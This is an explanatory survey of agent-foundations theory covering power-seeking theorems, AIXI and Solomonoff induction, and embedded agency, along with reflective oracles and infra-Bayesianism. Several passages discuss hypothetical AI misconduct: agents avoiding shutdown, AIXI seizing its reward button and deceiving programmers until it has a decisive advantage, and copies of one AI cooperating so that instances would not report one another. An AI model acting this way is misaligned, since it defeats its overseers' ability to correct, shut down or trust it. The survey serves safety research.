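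The main theorem doesn't assume that every state's reward comes from the same distribution, which would be unrealistic. A reward function that gives 1 to the first action's single final state and 0 to the three beyond the junction makes the first action optimal. If the rewards are shuffled among the four final states, the 1 lies beyond the junction in three out of four arrangements, and the second action is optimal. Turner and colleagues prove more generally that, under certain conditions on the environment, if one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, at least as many shuffled reward functions favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. Shutdown is often a single state that the agent can't leave, so most reward functions favour avoiding it.

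*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) raises the guaranteed share of reward functions that favour avoiding shutdown from a half to three quarters in a toy environment with one shutdown state. It suggests that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

The theorem is not true by definition. In one environment Turner and colleagues describe, one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The move to the higher-power state is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

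### From the theorem to real systems

The theorem applies to an agent that sees the whole state of a finite world and follows an exactly optimal policy. The result about shutdown also requires the agent to care only about its long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues warn that learned policies are rarely optimal and that their work doesn't prove that a superintelligence would seek power. They also did not yet understand when an agent that seeks power in their sense would take power from others.

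Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption of optimality and find that it is enough for a decision-making process to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing one of its settings can redirect it towards different outcomes. This covers some agents that only learn from experience or choose imperfectly.

The paper also assumes that an agent's goal is the reward function used in training. Turner has since called this a misconception that can badly distort people's understanding of how AI works. He thinks reward is a signal that changes a network during training and doesn't necessarily make the network want reward. A later version of the paper includes a footnote acknowledging that it "assumes that reward functions reasonably describe a trained agent's goals". Counting reward functions is therefore a poor way to estimate how likely a trained system is to seek power.

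Thorstad objects to the counting itself. His counterexample replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and which it can never leave. In the small example, if the first action led to a choice among ten such states, that action would be optimal with probability 10/13, or about 77%. By the same reasoning, most agents would now choose to count sheep. If that is right, designers have an easy fix, which is to add Dreamland. If it is wrong because a sensible agent would treat all the sheep-counting states alike, then it was also wrong to draw conclusions from shutdown being only one state.

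He also asks why it matters what an agent would do if someone shuffled its values. He would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Most ways of shuffling his values would make him a criminal, because there are many more crimes he could commit, but this doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this objection, noting that designers try to specify good reward functions, but they suspect that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

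These objections are convincing against anyone who treats the theorem as a proof of danger. Thorstad also expects, more optimistically, that a superintelligence with imperfect training could still reliably conclude that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This claim is weaker, because a system can understand what people value without sharing those values. Whether training produces both the understanding and the values is an empirical question, and a theorem about shuffled rewards can't settle it either way.

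### What a capable agent has to know

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes a firmer prediction about agents that people can give many different goals. Some goals have a single step, such as reaching a certain state. Others are sequences of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between two such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer.

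Suppose that for every goal of up to n steps, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. Let P be the true probability that a given action in one state leads to another. Then anyone who knows the agent's policy can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

If P is 0.5 and the agent is optimal (δ = 0), the error is at most 0.1 for goals of 51 steps and 0.01 for goals of 5,001 steps. If the agent is guaranteed only half the best possible chance of success, the bound for 51 steps rises to about 0.14. So even an agent that often fails must have a good model of its environment if it can pursue long enough goals.

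The proof extracts the model by giving the agent choices. For example, someone might want to know how often a robot succeeds when it jumps a gap. They let the robot choose between two goals for its next 100 jumps, which are to succeed at most 30 times or to succeed more than 30 times. A competent robot picks whichever is more likely. By raising the threshold until the robot switches, they can estimate its success rate without watching it jump.

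Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees all of them, that it can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities never change. They tested a simplified version of their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. They trained agents on recordings of random behaviour, and longer recordings made the agents better at long goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of them. The method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n.

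Agents that care only about the next step are an exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal while its policy reveals nothing about the transition probabilities.

This result avoids a weakness of theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's. Leonard Savage proved a similar theorem in which an observer infers an agent's utilities and beliefs from its preferences. But an observer may be able to assign beliefs and utilities even to an agent that acts at random, so those beliefs need not match anything the agent has learned. The model that Richens and colleagues extract must be close to the truth, because the agent couldn't have succeeded otherwise.

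The theorem implies that the policy of a superintelligence able to achieve many long-term goals will encode an accurate model of its environment, however it was trained. People might extract this model and use it to check the agent's plans, which could help with safety, but nobody has a version of the method that works at real-world scale. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. Nor can it be used to predict what a superintelligence would want, because the people studying the agent supply its goals.

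*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes some of the result's assumptions, extending it to agents that see only part of their environment. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the result as a reason to train language models to simulate the environments in which AI agents work, so theory about agents has helped to motivate building more capable ones.

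### Is anyone confused about agency?

Many people in agent foundations say that "we are confused about agency", often as a reason to delay advanced AI until the mathematics is better. Cole Wyeth, who works in the field, argued in *We are confused about agency* (2026) that the phrase had become a way to signal membership in it, and he was about 65% confident that the phrase is wrong. Decision theory, economics, game theory and learning theory already share powerful concepts, such as probability. He compared agency to life, which has general principles such as evolution but also a huge variety of mechanisms that no short theory fully covers.

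Wyeth sees agents as an "empirical cluster" of systems that share properties such as learning and planning to hit narrow targets, and he doesn't expect a sharp definition. When a commenter gave him a list of cases, he counted a nematode worm, a dog, the company Amazon and AIXI as agents. He considered a thermostat a very weak agent at best, said evolution was not one, and thought the idea was sometimes useful for the United Kingdom. He would rather study the safety-relevant properties of particular systems than settle the borderline cases.

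Ngo replied that the problem is with the current paradigm, expected-utility maximisation. He thinks its anomalies point to a better theory, much as anomalies in physics led to Einstein's account of space and time. Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents, but that he sees no reason to expect an equally elegant theory for agents with limited computation. Their disagreement resembles the older one over whether intelligence is more like momentum or fitness. The gaps in the coherence arguments show that the current theory is incomplete, but not that an elegant replacement exists.

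Another participant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, defended the word "confused" with the example of a biologist in 1900, who knew about evolution but had no concept of the networks through which genes regulate one another, and so was confused about something fundamental without being able to name it. He argued that this matters for safety because a mind that can rewrite itself may discard some of its features, and researchers need to understand minds in general to know which ones will last. Wyeth prefers to work directly on narrower problems, such as what it would mean for a system to reliably allow people to correct it. Researchers can start on those problems without a definition of agency, but if Benson-Tilsen is right, a solution could fail once the system begins to change itself.

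## The ideal learner: universal induction and AIXI

AIXI was one of the clear cases on Wyeth's list of agents. Unlike a dog or a company, it has an exact definition, so theorists can prove things about it without first settling what counts as an agent. Hutter built it by combining a method of prediction with a method of planning.

### Weighing every explanation

Ray Solomonoff published universal induction, a method of prediction, in 1964. A learner sees a sequence of bits one at a time and estimates the probability that the next one is a 1. Solomonoff's learner considers every computer program that could be producing the sequence, including programs that only set the probability of each bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) presents his prior as a combination of two old principles. Epicurus taught people to keep every theory that fits the evidence, so every program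 gets some weight. Occam's razor favours simple theories, so a program ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^−ℓ.

Suppose the learner considers only two programs: "fair coin", which is 3 bits long, and "always 1", which is 8 bits long. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/256, so "fair coin" starts 32 to 1 ahead. Each 1 that appears halves the weight of "fair coin", which gave it a 50% chance, and leaves the weight of "always 1" unchanged. After five 1s in a row, the two weights are equal, and the learner gives the next bit a 75% chance of being a 1. After ten, "always 1" leads by 32 to 1, and the chance of another 1 is about 98.5%. A single 0 would reduce the weight of "always 1" to zero.

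Some older methods could never reach this conclusion. If a learner starts by spreading its belief evenly over every possible proportion of black ravens, the hypothesis that exactly 100% are black has zero probability, and this remains true after the learner sees a million black ravens. Solomonoff's learner avoids this because "always 1" is a program and has some weight from the start.

### A limit on total error

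Let μₜ be the true probability that bit t is a 1, given the bits before it, and let ξₜ be the learner's estimate. The Kolmogorov complexity K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the true probabilities. Then

Σₜ E[(ξₜ − μₜ)²] ≤ K(μ) ln 2

where E averages over the sequences that the true process might produce. The sum runs over the whole infinite sequence, yet the total is finite, so the learner's errors must shrink towards zero. If the shortest program takes 1,000 bits, the total is at most 693. On average, the learner's estimate can then be wrong by 0.1 or more on at most about 69,300 bits, even if it sees trillions. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* calls Solomonoff's original version of this bound the key result that justifies using his method for long, simple sequences.

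The guarantee assumes only that some program computes the true probabilities. This is a form of realizability, the assumption that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. The bound doesn't limit when the errors happen. For a sequence with no randomness, the learner makes at most as many wrong guesses as there are bits in the shortest program that generates it. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, point out that if this program has more bits than the learner has guesses in its lifetime, the learner has no guarantee of ever guessing well.

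### From prediction to action

An agent also has to choose. In each cycle k, AIXI takes an action aₖ and receives a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a reward rₖ. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, replaced the unknown true environment in the standard equations of planning with Solomonoff's mixture of programs. For an agent that lives for m cycles, this gives

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(eₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(eₘ) (rₖ + … + rₘ) × ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ)

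ξ(e₁…eₘ | a₁…aₘ) = Σ 2^−ℓ(q), over every program q that outputs e₁…eₘ when it receives a₁…aₘ

The second line describes the learner. Each program q is a possible world that turns actions into percepts, and ξ is the total weight of the worlds that fit a given history. In the first line, (rₖ + … + rₘ) is the reward still to come. Each Σ averages over the possible next percepts, and each max picks the action with the best average. The calculation works backwards from the end of the agent's life, as in Shannon's chess tree, but AIXI averages over everything its environment might do instead of assuming an opponent's best reply. "Arg max" means that, at the top of the tree, AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

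Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, turned the same mixture into a measure of intelligence. They define intelligence informally as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The score of a policy π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^−K(μ) × V(π, μ), over all computable environments μ

V(π, μ) is the policy's expected total reward in environment μ, scaled so that the total never exceeds 1. It represents the ability to achieve goals, because each environment determines what earns reward. The sum covers the wide range of environments by including every computable one, and the factor 2^−K(μ) gives simple environments more weight. Deep Blue would score very low, because it can only play chess, and chess is one environment with a small weight. A crude program that records which actions have brought reward and usually repeats the best one would score higher.

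AIXI is optimal in the sense that it maximises this kind of average, so it gets the highest possible score by construction. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a questioner who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each. A player who says yes gets the note, so after a few rounds any sensible player always says yes. In the thirteenth round, the questioner shoots anyone who says yes. A player who failed to notice the pattern might say no and survive.

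### What the ideal predicts

Genewein and colleagues use the model to set an upper limit on data efficiency. Averaged over all computable environments, with simpler ones weighted more, no predictor makes fewer errors than Solomonoff's. After five 1s in a row, the ideal learner is still uncertain whether the source is a fair coin or always produces 1, and more computation would not help because it has already used all the evidence. A superintelligence would face the same limit and would often have to run experiments. The limit applies to learning methods that start from the same data, so a fair comparison with a language model would first give AIXI all the text the language model was trained on. A specialised system can beat AIXI on a narrow set of tasks, and AIXI is sure to win only as the set broadens towards everything computable.

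In this model, an ideal agent also explores only when exploring raises its expected reward. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 0.6. AIXI has never tried a second lever, and assigns a 25% chance that it always gives 1 and a 75% chance that it always gives 0. With n pulls left, sticking to the first lever earns 0.6n. Trying the second once and then keeping the better one earns 0.25n + 0.75 × 0.6(n − 1) on average, or 0.7n − 0.45, which exceeds 0.6n when at least five pulls are left. AIXI needs no separate curiosity drive. It tries the lever because what it learns could raise its reward, and it ignores questions whose answers couldn't change its plans. Once it is confident enough, it stops exploring, even if it is wrong about what it has not tried.

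The most worrying prediction is that AIXI may try to seize the channel that delivers its reward, because its equation adds up rewards wherever they come from. Suppose a company rewards AIXI by pressing a button, and honest work earns an average of 0.8 per cycle. If AIXI seized the button, it could give itself 1 per cycle, but if it tried and failed, the company would switch it off and it would get nothing more. Over a long future, trying to seize the button beats honest work whenever the chance of success is above 80%. Below that, AIXI does better to work honestly and look for ways to improve its chances. Soares and Fallenstein expect agents with high Legg–Hutter scores to behave like this. They warn that punishing such an agent for its attempts would only encourage it to deceive and placate its programmers until it had a decisive advantage.

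Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, say that AIXI would arguably seek power at its creators' expense whatever kind of reward they chose. The incentive follows directly from AIXI's equation once AIXI believes it can take control of its reward channel, though whether it comes to believe this depends on its prior and experience. The forecast is much less secure for a trained neural network, because it requires the network to pursue future reward as its goal, which Turner doesn't take for granted.

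### Beyond any computer

No computer can run AIXI, because computing the weight of a history requires knowing which programs would eventually produce it, and no algorithm can determine this for every program. Hutter described a bounded version, AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long and runs each for at most t steps. He proved that it is at least as good, in a certain formal sense, as any other agent within those limits. Its computing time grows in proportion to t × 2^l. For programs of 100 bits, about the size of twelve characters of text, 2^l is more than 10^30. The intelligence score can't be computed exactly either, so Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, studied whether an approximation could serve as a practical test.

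Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, which doesn't explain how to build a modern engine. They consider AIXI the best available account of machine intelligence at its limit, and they cite arguments that pretraining a language model approximates universal prediction. But they acknowledge that this theory is not the main driver of modern AI, and that engineers may build a superintelligence before anyone unifies the theory with deep learning. AIXI also considers only computable worlds, and because it is itself incomputable, it cannot consider a world that contains AIXI.

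### The language of the programs

The length of a program depends on the machine that runs it, so theorists have to choose a machine. A pattern that takes a few bits to describe on one universal machine may take thousands on another. This is a modest problem for prediction, because any universal machine can imitate any other with an interpreter of fixed length. Switching machines therefore adds at most that length to K(μ). A 1,000-bit interpreter raises the limit on total error by at most 693.

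Leike and Hutter showed that AIXI has no such protection against a bad prior. For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", they construct what they call a dogmatic prior. It gives most of the weight to a world that looks normal while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once the agent deviates. While AIXI follows the policy, it sees what it would see in an ordinary world, so it never gets evidence that deviating is safe. They prove that AIXI will follow the policy for as long as it expects more than some small reward ε from doing so. If ε is 0.01 and doing nothing yields an average reward of 0.02 per cycle, AIXI keeps doing nothing even if another action would yield 1.

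With a prior like this, AIXI can score close to the minimum on an intelligence test that uses a different prior. If the test itself uses a dogmatic prior, a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Jan Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that stops AIXItl from taking any action. Hutter had also proved that no policy does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that this result doesn't set AIXI apart, since it holds for every policy. For each one, some computable environment rewards it and punishes policies that act differently.

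The objection that nobody would choose such a perverse machine depends on a way to tell which machines are natural. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* suggests that a natural machine has no extreme biases, and that the test could be whether it has a short interpreter on an agreed reference machine. But researchers have not agreed on a reference machine. The test is also weak, because the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to imitate the ordinary machine when ε is 0.01, and an ordinary machine can imitate the dogmatic one with a fairly short program if the policy is simple.

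These results mean that a forecast of the form "AIXI would do this" is incomplete until someone specifies the prior, and that AIXI's optimality can't guarantee good performance in the actual world. They don't make superintelligence any less likely, because an agent whose prior keeps it idle is by definition not a superintelligence.

### Exploring without disaster

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, whose average shortfall from the best possible performance shrinks to zero whichever machine defines its prior. Leike and Hutter object that it has to take actions it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Its average shortfall can also shrink to zero because it has fallen into a trap, where it can no longer affect its rewards and so no policy would do better. Any agent guaranteed to learn the best policy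 in every environment must eventually try every finite sequence of actions, including those that destroy it.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) instead uses something like the dogmatic prior's threat to make an agent safer. The real rewards in its design are between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior allows for rewards as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent sees little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose. Suppose L is 99 and the agent earns 0.9 per step by familiar means. A scheme that might raise this to 1 forever, but might bring −99 forever, is worth trying only if the agent puts the chance of the bad outcome below one in a thousand. A trusted mentor, either a person or another AI system, takes over whenever the agent expects to do badly. Mentors also take over at random times to explore, but less and less often. At step one million,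 the chance that a mentor begins such a turn is 1%.

The agent provably ends up matching or beating its best mentor almost all the time. When it acts on its own, it also provably never brings about an event that is simple to define unless a mentor has done so before. So if no mentor has ever tampered with the reward channel, and a short program could recognise tampering from the record of actions and percepts, the agent won't be the first to tamper.

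This is one of the few proved safety results for an agent as general as AIXI, but it is narrow. It doesn't cover dangers that take a long program to describe or that leave no trace in the record. Caution also slows learning. With L at 99, a single term in the bound on the agent's shortfall is so large that the bound rules out nothing for the first 200 trillion steps. The agent might learn much faster, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Nobody can run the agent exactly, because it maximises reward over a universal mixture.

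### Finding diamonds in a program

Designers could instead change the goal. Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's sum of rewards with a utility function over its whole history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists if the function is continuous, which roughly means that later events make less and less difference. In their example of a discontinuous function, an agent that first presses a button at step t gets utility 1 − 1/t. Pressing it one step later is always better, so there is no best policy, and an agent that always waits gets nothing.

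Their utility functions also raise the question of how an agent should interpret one of its programs ceasing to produce output. Many theorists treat this as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that it could instead represent ignorance about what comes next, with the agent assuming the worst. The interpretation can reverse the agent's behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1, while a risky one is equally likely to give a reward of 2 or end the interaction. The first step has a weight of 1/2, and the weight halves with each later step. Always playing safe is worth 1. Always taking the risk is worth 2/3 if the agent treats the end as death, with zero reward. It is worth 4/3 if the agent treats the end as ignorance, because the worst it can then imagine is a reward of 1 per step.

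Even these broader goals are about what the agent does and sees. An agent whose goal is for its camera to show diamonds could put a picture of diamonds in front of the lens. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that a goal must score the state of the world, and they test the idea on the simple goal of making as much diamond as possible. A programmer can define diamond precisely as carbon atoms in a certain arrangement. But AIXI's models of the world are arbitrary programs, selected because they predict its percepts. Nothing in such a program is labeled "carbon", and its variables need not correspond to atoms. Soares and Fallenstein call the task of finding a goal's objects inside a learned model the ontology identification problem, where an ontology is the set of things that exist according to a model.

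Learning makes the problem harder. A programmer might define carbon atoms in a program that tracks particles with definite positions, but as evidence accumulates, the agent shifts its weight to a program based on quantum physics, where that definition no longer refers to anything. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and argues that the agent needs a well-defined way to resolve it before it can plan towards its goal. Designers could prevent the crisis by fixing the agent's model in advance, but then the agent could never correct mistaken physics. A reward signal avoids the difficulty, because the agent can recognise a reward under any theory of the world, but it also gives the agent a reason to seize the button that delivers the reward.

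## Agents that are part of the world they model

AIXI can learn about the button that delivers its reward, but its equation doesn't include the computer that runs AIXI. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but doesn't believe that the game is simulating them. Nothing that happens in the game can change how the player thinks. A real AI system is an embedded agent, meaning a physical part of the environment it models and acts on. It runs on chips that can overheat or lose power, in a building that people can enter.

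### Alexei and Emmy

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to contrast an agent outside the world it models with one inside it. Alexei plays a video game. He can hold every possible game in his head and looks for the button presses that lead to the best result. He never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice is a fact about that world, so it is unclear what it means to compare it with choices she will never make. She can rewrite herself or build a smarter successor, and needs some reason to trust the result. She is also made of parts, and one she sets up to make money could start working against her other goals.

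Emmy is also smaller than her world. Suppose the world consists of 110 bits, and 100 of them are her memory. The world has 2^110 possible states and her memory has 2^100, so each state of her memory has to stand for about a thousand states of the world on average. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* points out that "an agent can't fit inside its own head," and a complete model of the world would have to include a model of Emmy as big as Emmy herself.

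A short program can describe a very large world, so Emmy might still know the correct laws of physics and how the world began. But she wouldn't have time to work out most of their consequences, and a Bayesian has to know what each hypothesis predicts.

An agent's beliefs can change the thing they describe. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a cartographer who wants to map a road before it is built. The builders will see her map and build the road differently, so any map she draws will be wrong. An agent is in a similar position when others can predict it and want to make its predictions false.

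According to LessWrong's index page *Embedded Agency*, the study of embedded agents is not yet a fully formalised research agenda. Researchers have made the most mathematical progress on what an agent should believe when its hypotheses can't describe the whole world.

### A coin that fits no hypothesis

Most proofs that Bayesian learning works assume realizability, meaning that the learner's hypotheses include the true environment. Demski and Garrabrant warn that without realizability, the learner's beliefs can swing back and forth forever.

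Suppose a learner thinks that a coin lands heads either 25% or 75% of the time, and begins by giving each hypothesis a 50% chance. In fact, the coin is fair. Each head triples the odds in favour of the 75% hypothesis, and each tail divides them by three. After h heads and t tails, the odds are

3^(h − t) to 1

When heads are four ahead, the odds are 81 to 1, so the learner is 98.8% sure that the coin favours heads, and it is equally sure of the opposite when tails are four ahead. If the coin is fair, the number of heads minus the number of tails is a random walk that reaches every whole number infinitely often, so the learner never stops switching between these near-certainties.

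More evidence makes the problem worse, because the typical gap between heads and tails grows with the square root of the number of tosses. After 10,000 tosses, there is about a 98% chance that the learner is at least 98.8% sure of one of its two false hypotheses.

Suppose the learner can bet on each toss. A bet on either side pays 1 if it is right and nothing if it is wrong, while a safe option always pays 0.6. A learner that is sure the coin favours heads expects 0.75 from betting on heads, so it bets, but it earns only 0.5 on average. A lead of one toss is enough to make it bet, since the learner then gives the leading side a 62.5% chance of landing next. Over 10,000 tosses, it would take the safe option only about 80 times, when heads and tails were level, and would earn about 990 less than if it had always taken the safe option.

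One guarantee holds even without realizability. Each prediction is scored by log₂(1/p), where p is the probability assigned to the actual outcome, so lower scores are better. The learner's total score is never more than one bit above either hypothesis's total, because the learner initially gave each hypothesis a probability of 1/2. But this guarantee is little help when every hypothesis is bad. Here, each hypothesis scores about 0.21 bits per toss worse than someone who knows the coin is fair.

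This guarantee is strong for AIXI because its list is so long that its predictions are, in total, almost as good as those of any program. Demski and Garrabrant point out that the proofs that AIXI also acts well assume that the true environment is on the list. A superintelligence would have a much shorter list, and would have particular trouble modelling systems as capable as itself.

### A grain of truth

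When agents learn about each other, realizability can be impossible to satisfy. Each agent needs a hypothesis that matches how the others behave, and their behaviour depends on their own hypotheses about that agent. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied agents whose priors contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each gives positive probability to the policies the others actually follow. They proved that if such agents play the same game repeatedly, and each does the best it can given its beliefs, their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could do better by changing its policy alone.

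To use this result, theorists need a set of policies that contains its own best responses. If an agent believes the other players might follow any policy in the set, its own best policy must also be in the set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives a small example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the example set cooperates until a certain round or until the other player defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. The best response to any mixture of these policies has the same form. But if the set also includes tit for tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move, it no longer contains the best response.

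An agent that considers a set of policies usually has to be more powerful than any policy in the set, as AIXI is.

### Oracles that answer questions about themselves

Two agents can't predict each other by running each other's programs, because the first would simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. In 2015 Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano avoided this problem by giving all the agents access to a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle.

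Each question names a program, an input and a probability p, and asks whether the program outputs 1 with a probability greater than p. The oracle follows three rules:

- If the probability of a 1 is greater than p, it answers yes.
- If the probability of a 0 is greater than 1 − p, it answers no.
- Otherwise, it may answer at random.

The third rule prevents paradoxes. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to output 1, and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be false. Always answering no fails in the same way. But if the oracle answers yes with probability 1/2, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the third rule permits a random answer in that case.

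An agent can also use the oracle to make decisions. Suppose actions A and B have expected values V(A) and V(B) between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (V(A) − V(B) + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If V(A) is 0.7 and V(B) is 0.5, the probability is 0.6, so the oracle answers yes and the agent takes A. If the two values are equal, the oracle can answer at random. Players need this randomness in matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, because a predictable player will lose to an opponent who notices the pattern.

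Leike and colleagues prove that the policies computable with a reflective oracle include every ordinary computable policy and the best policies for Bayesian agents that consider every environment computable with the oracle. Such a Bayesian agent can therefore give positive probability to the true environment even when it contains other equally powerful agents.

The 2016 paper did not fully solve Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) completed the proof that Bayesian players who know the rules of a repeated game end up close to a Nash equilibrium. Earlier theorists had shown that no set of policies could satisfy several reasonable conditions at once. The paper's set of policies is consistent with that result because it violates one of the conditions, which roughly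 requires every randomised policy in the set to have a deterministic version that is also in the set.

The guarantee can fail if the players also have to learn the rules. Leike and colleagues describe two players of matching pennies with dogmatic priors like the ones that can paralyse AIXI. The first repeats heads, heads, tails, and the second always plays heads, winning only a third of the rounds. The second player could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but it never tries because it believes that playing anything but heads would probably bring zero reward forever.

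Agents that use Thompson sampling converge to an approximate equilibrium, even in unknown games. They pick a hypothesis at random, weighted by their current beliefs, act for a while as if it were true, and then pick again. This makes them explore enough to correct a bad prior, though exploring can be disastrous in a world with traps.

### What the oracle costs

No computer can act as a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that at least one is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses at each answer that gets as close as anyone likes to the right one, although nobody can tell when a guess is close enough. At stage k, their program has approximate answers to the first k questions and checks them for consistency by running the programs involved for k steps. If it can't extend its answers consistently to the next question, it changes earlier ones. Each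 stage has only finitely many options, so the answers eventually settle.

Wyeth and Hutter consider AIXI with a reflective oracle an excellent approach to embedded agents, partly because nobody has proved an equally good computability result for ordinary AIXI. They say the approach's serious limitation is that the agent still has unlimited computation. An agent that can already compute everything it needs has no obvious reason to make itself smarter, so it is a poor model of an AI system deciding whether to improve its own intelligence.

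Wyeth and Hutter also study a simpler repair without an oracle, in which AIXI uses Solomonoff's method to predict its own actions along with its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the predictor can fail to learn even a trivial environment that repeats each of the agent's actions back to it. However, their proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and nobody knows whether the agent would choose such a sequence itself. Rescaling the predictor's probabilities to add up to 1 lets it learn every deterministic environment, whatever the actions.

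Reflective oracles also pose a coordination problem, because many different oracles satisfy the three rules and the theorems about groups require every agent to use the same one. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (Kosoy, 2023) objects that someone would essentially have to design all the agents centrally to make them compatible. Wyeth and colleagues also find the assumption hard to justify in general, though they think it is more reasonable for an agent that predicts itself, or for the parts of a single mind. This greatly weakens the theorems as forecasts about superintelligences from rival companies, which would not share an oracle.

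### Predicting oneself

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses reflective oracles to remove the boundary between an agent and its environment. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that contains the agent, so the agent has to predict its own actions as well as its observations. Its prior favours simpler hypotheses, as AIXI's does.

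This prior favours universes whose inhabitants resemble one another, because such universes have shorter descriptions. If each agent's program is 1,000 bits long, describing two unrelated agents takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies of one agent takes little more than 1,000. The agent therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. In a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself, it cooperates because it expects the copy to make the same choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is rational.

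Meulemans and colleagues prove that the agent's predictions converge on the truth if the true universe is among its hypotheses. They also show that groups of these agents converge on a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs. An agent can still stay wrong about what would follow from actions it never takes, so convergence doesn't guarantee a good outcome.

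Like the other agents with oracles, these need unlimited computation. But Meulemans and colleagues compare them to current AI agents built on language models, which also use one model to predict both actions and observations. If the result about copies also holds for current agents, several instances of one AI system might cooperate without communicating. That would be a problem for any safety plan that relies on the instances to report one another.

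### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy wants a general mathematical theory of intelligent agents that would let researchers prove that a particular design is aligned, given certain assumptions, much as cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure. People would still have to check that the assumptions hold in the real system, but Kosoy considers this much better than a chain of informal arguments, any of which could contain an unnoticed mistake.

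The agenda starts from AIXI and lists five problems with it:

1. AIXI needs unlimited computation.
2. It does well on average over many environments, but has no guarantee for any particular one.
3. Its goals concern only what it observes.
4. It judges how simple a theory is from its own point of view. Physics is simple as an account of particles, but would be horribly complicated as an account of the colours on someone's retina.
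5. The theory describes ideal agents and gives no good way to recognise real ones.

The second problem has several causes. Learning theorists usually try to limit an agent's regret, which is how much less reward it gets than the best policy for its actual environment. Traps can make this impossible. If one of two doors leads to permanent ruin and nothing shows which, no learning method can help. Passwords also make it difficult, because a 30-bit password adds only about 30 bits to the description of a world but takes an agent more than 500 million guesses on average to find.

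The remaining cause is the lack of realizability. Theorists have a well-developed theory of how to predict without it, but know much less about how to act. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and a co-author introduced in 2020, is mainly an attempt to solve this second problem. People often confuse it with the whole agenda, but solving this problem alone would leave the others largely unsolved.

### Planning for the worst case

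In infra-Bayesianism, a hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, with no probabilities assigned to its members. For each policy, the agent calculates the expected reward under the distribution that makes it lowest. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward.

In the coin example, suppose the agent's set contains every chance of heads from 25% to 75%. A bet on either side has a worst-case expected payoff of 0.25, and choosing a side at random guarantees an expected payoff of 0.5. The safe option guarantees 0.6, so the agent takes it, while the overconfident Bayesian bets and earns 0.5 on average.

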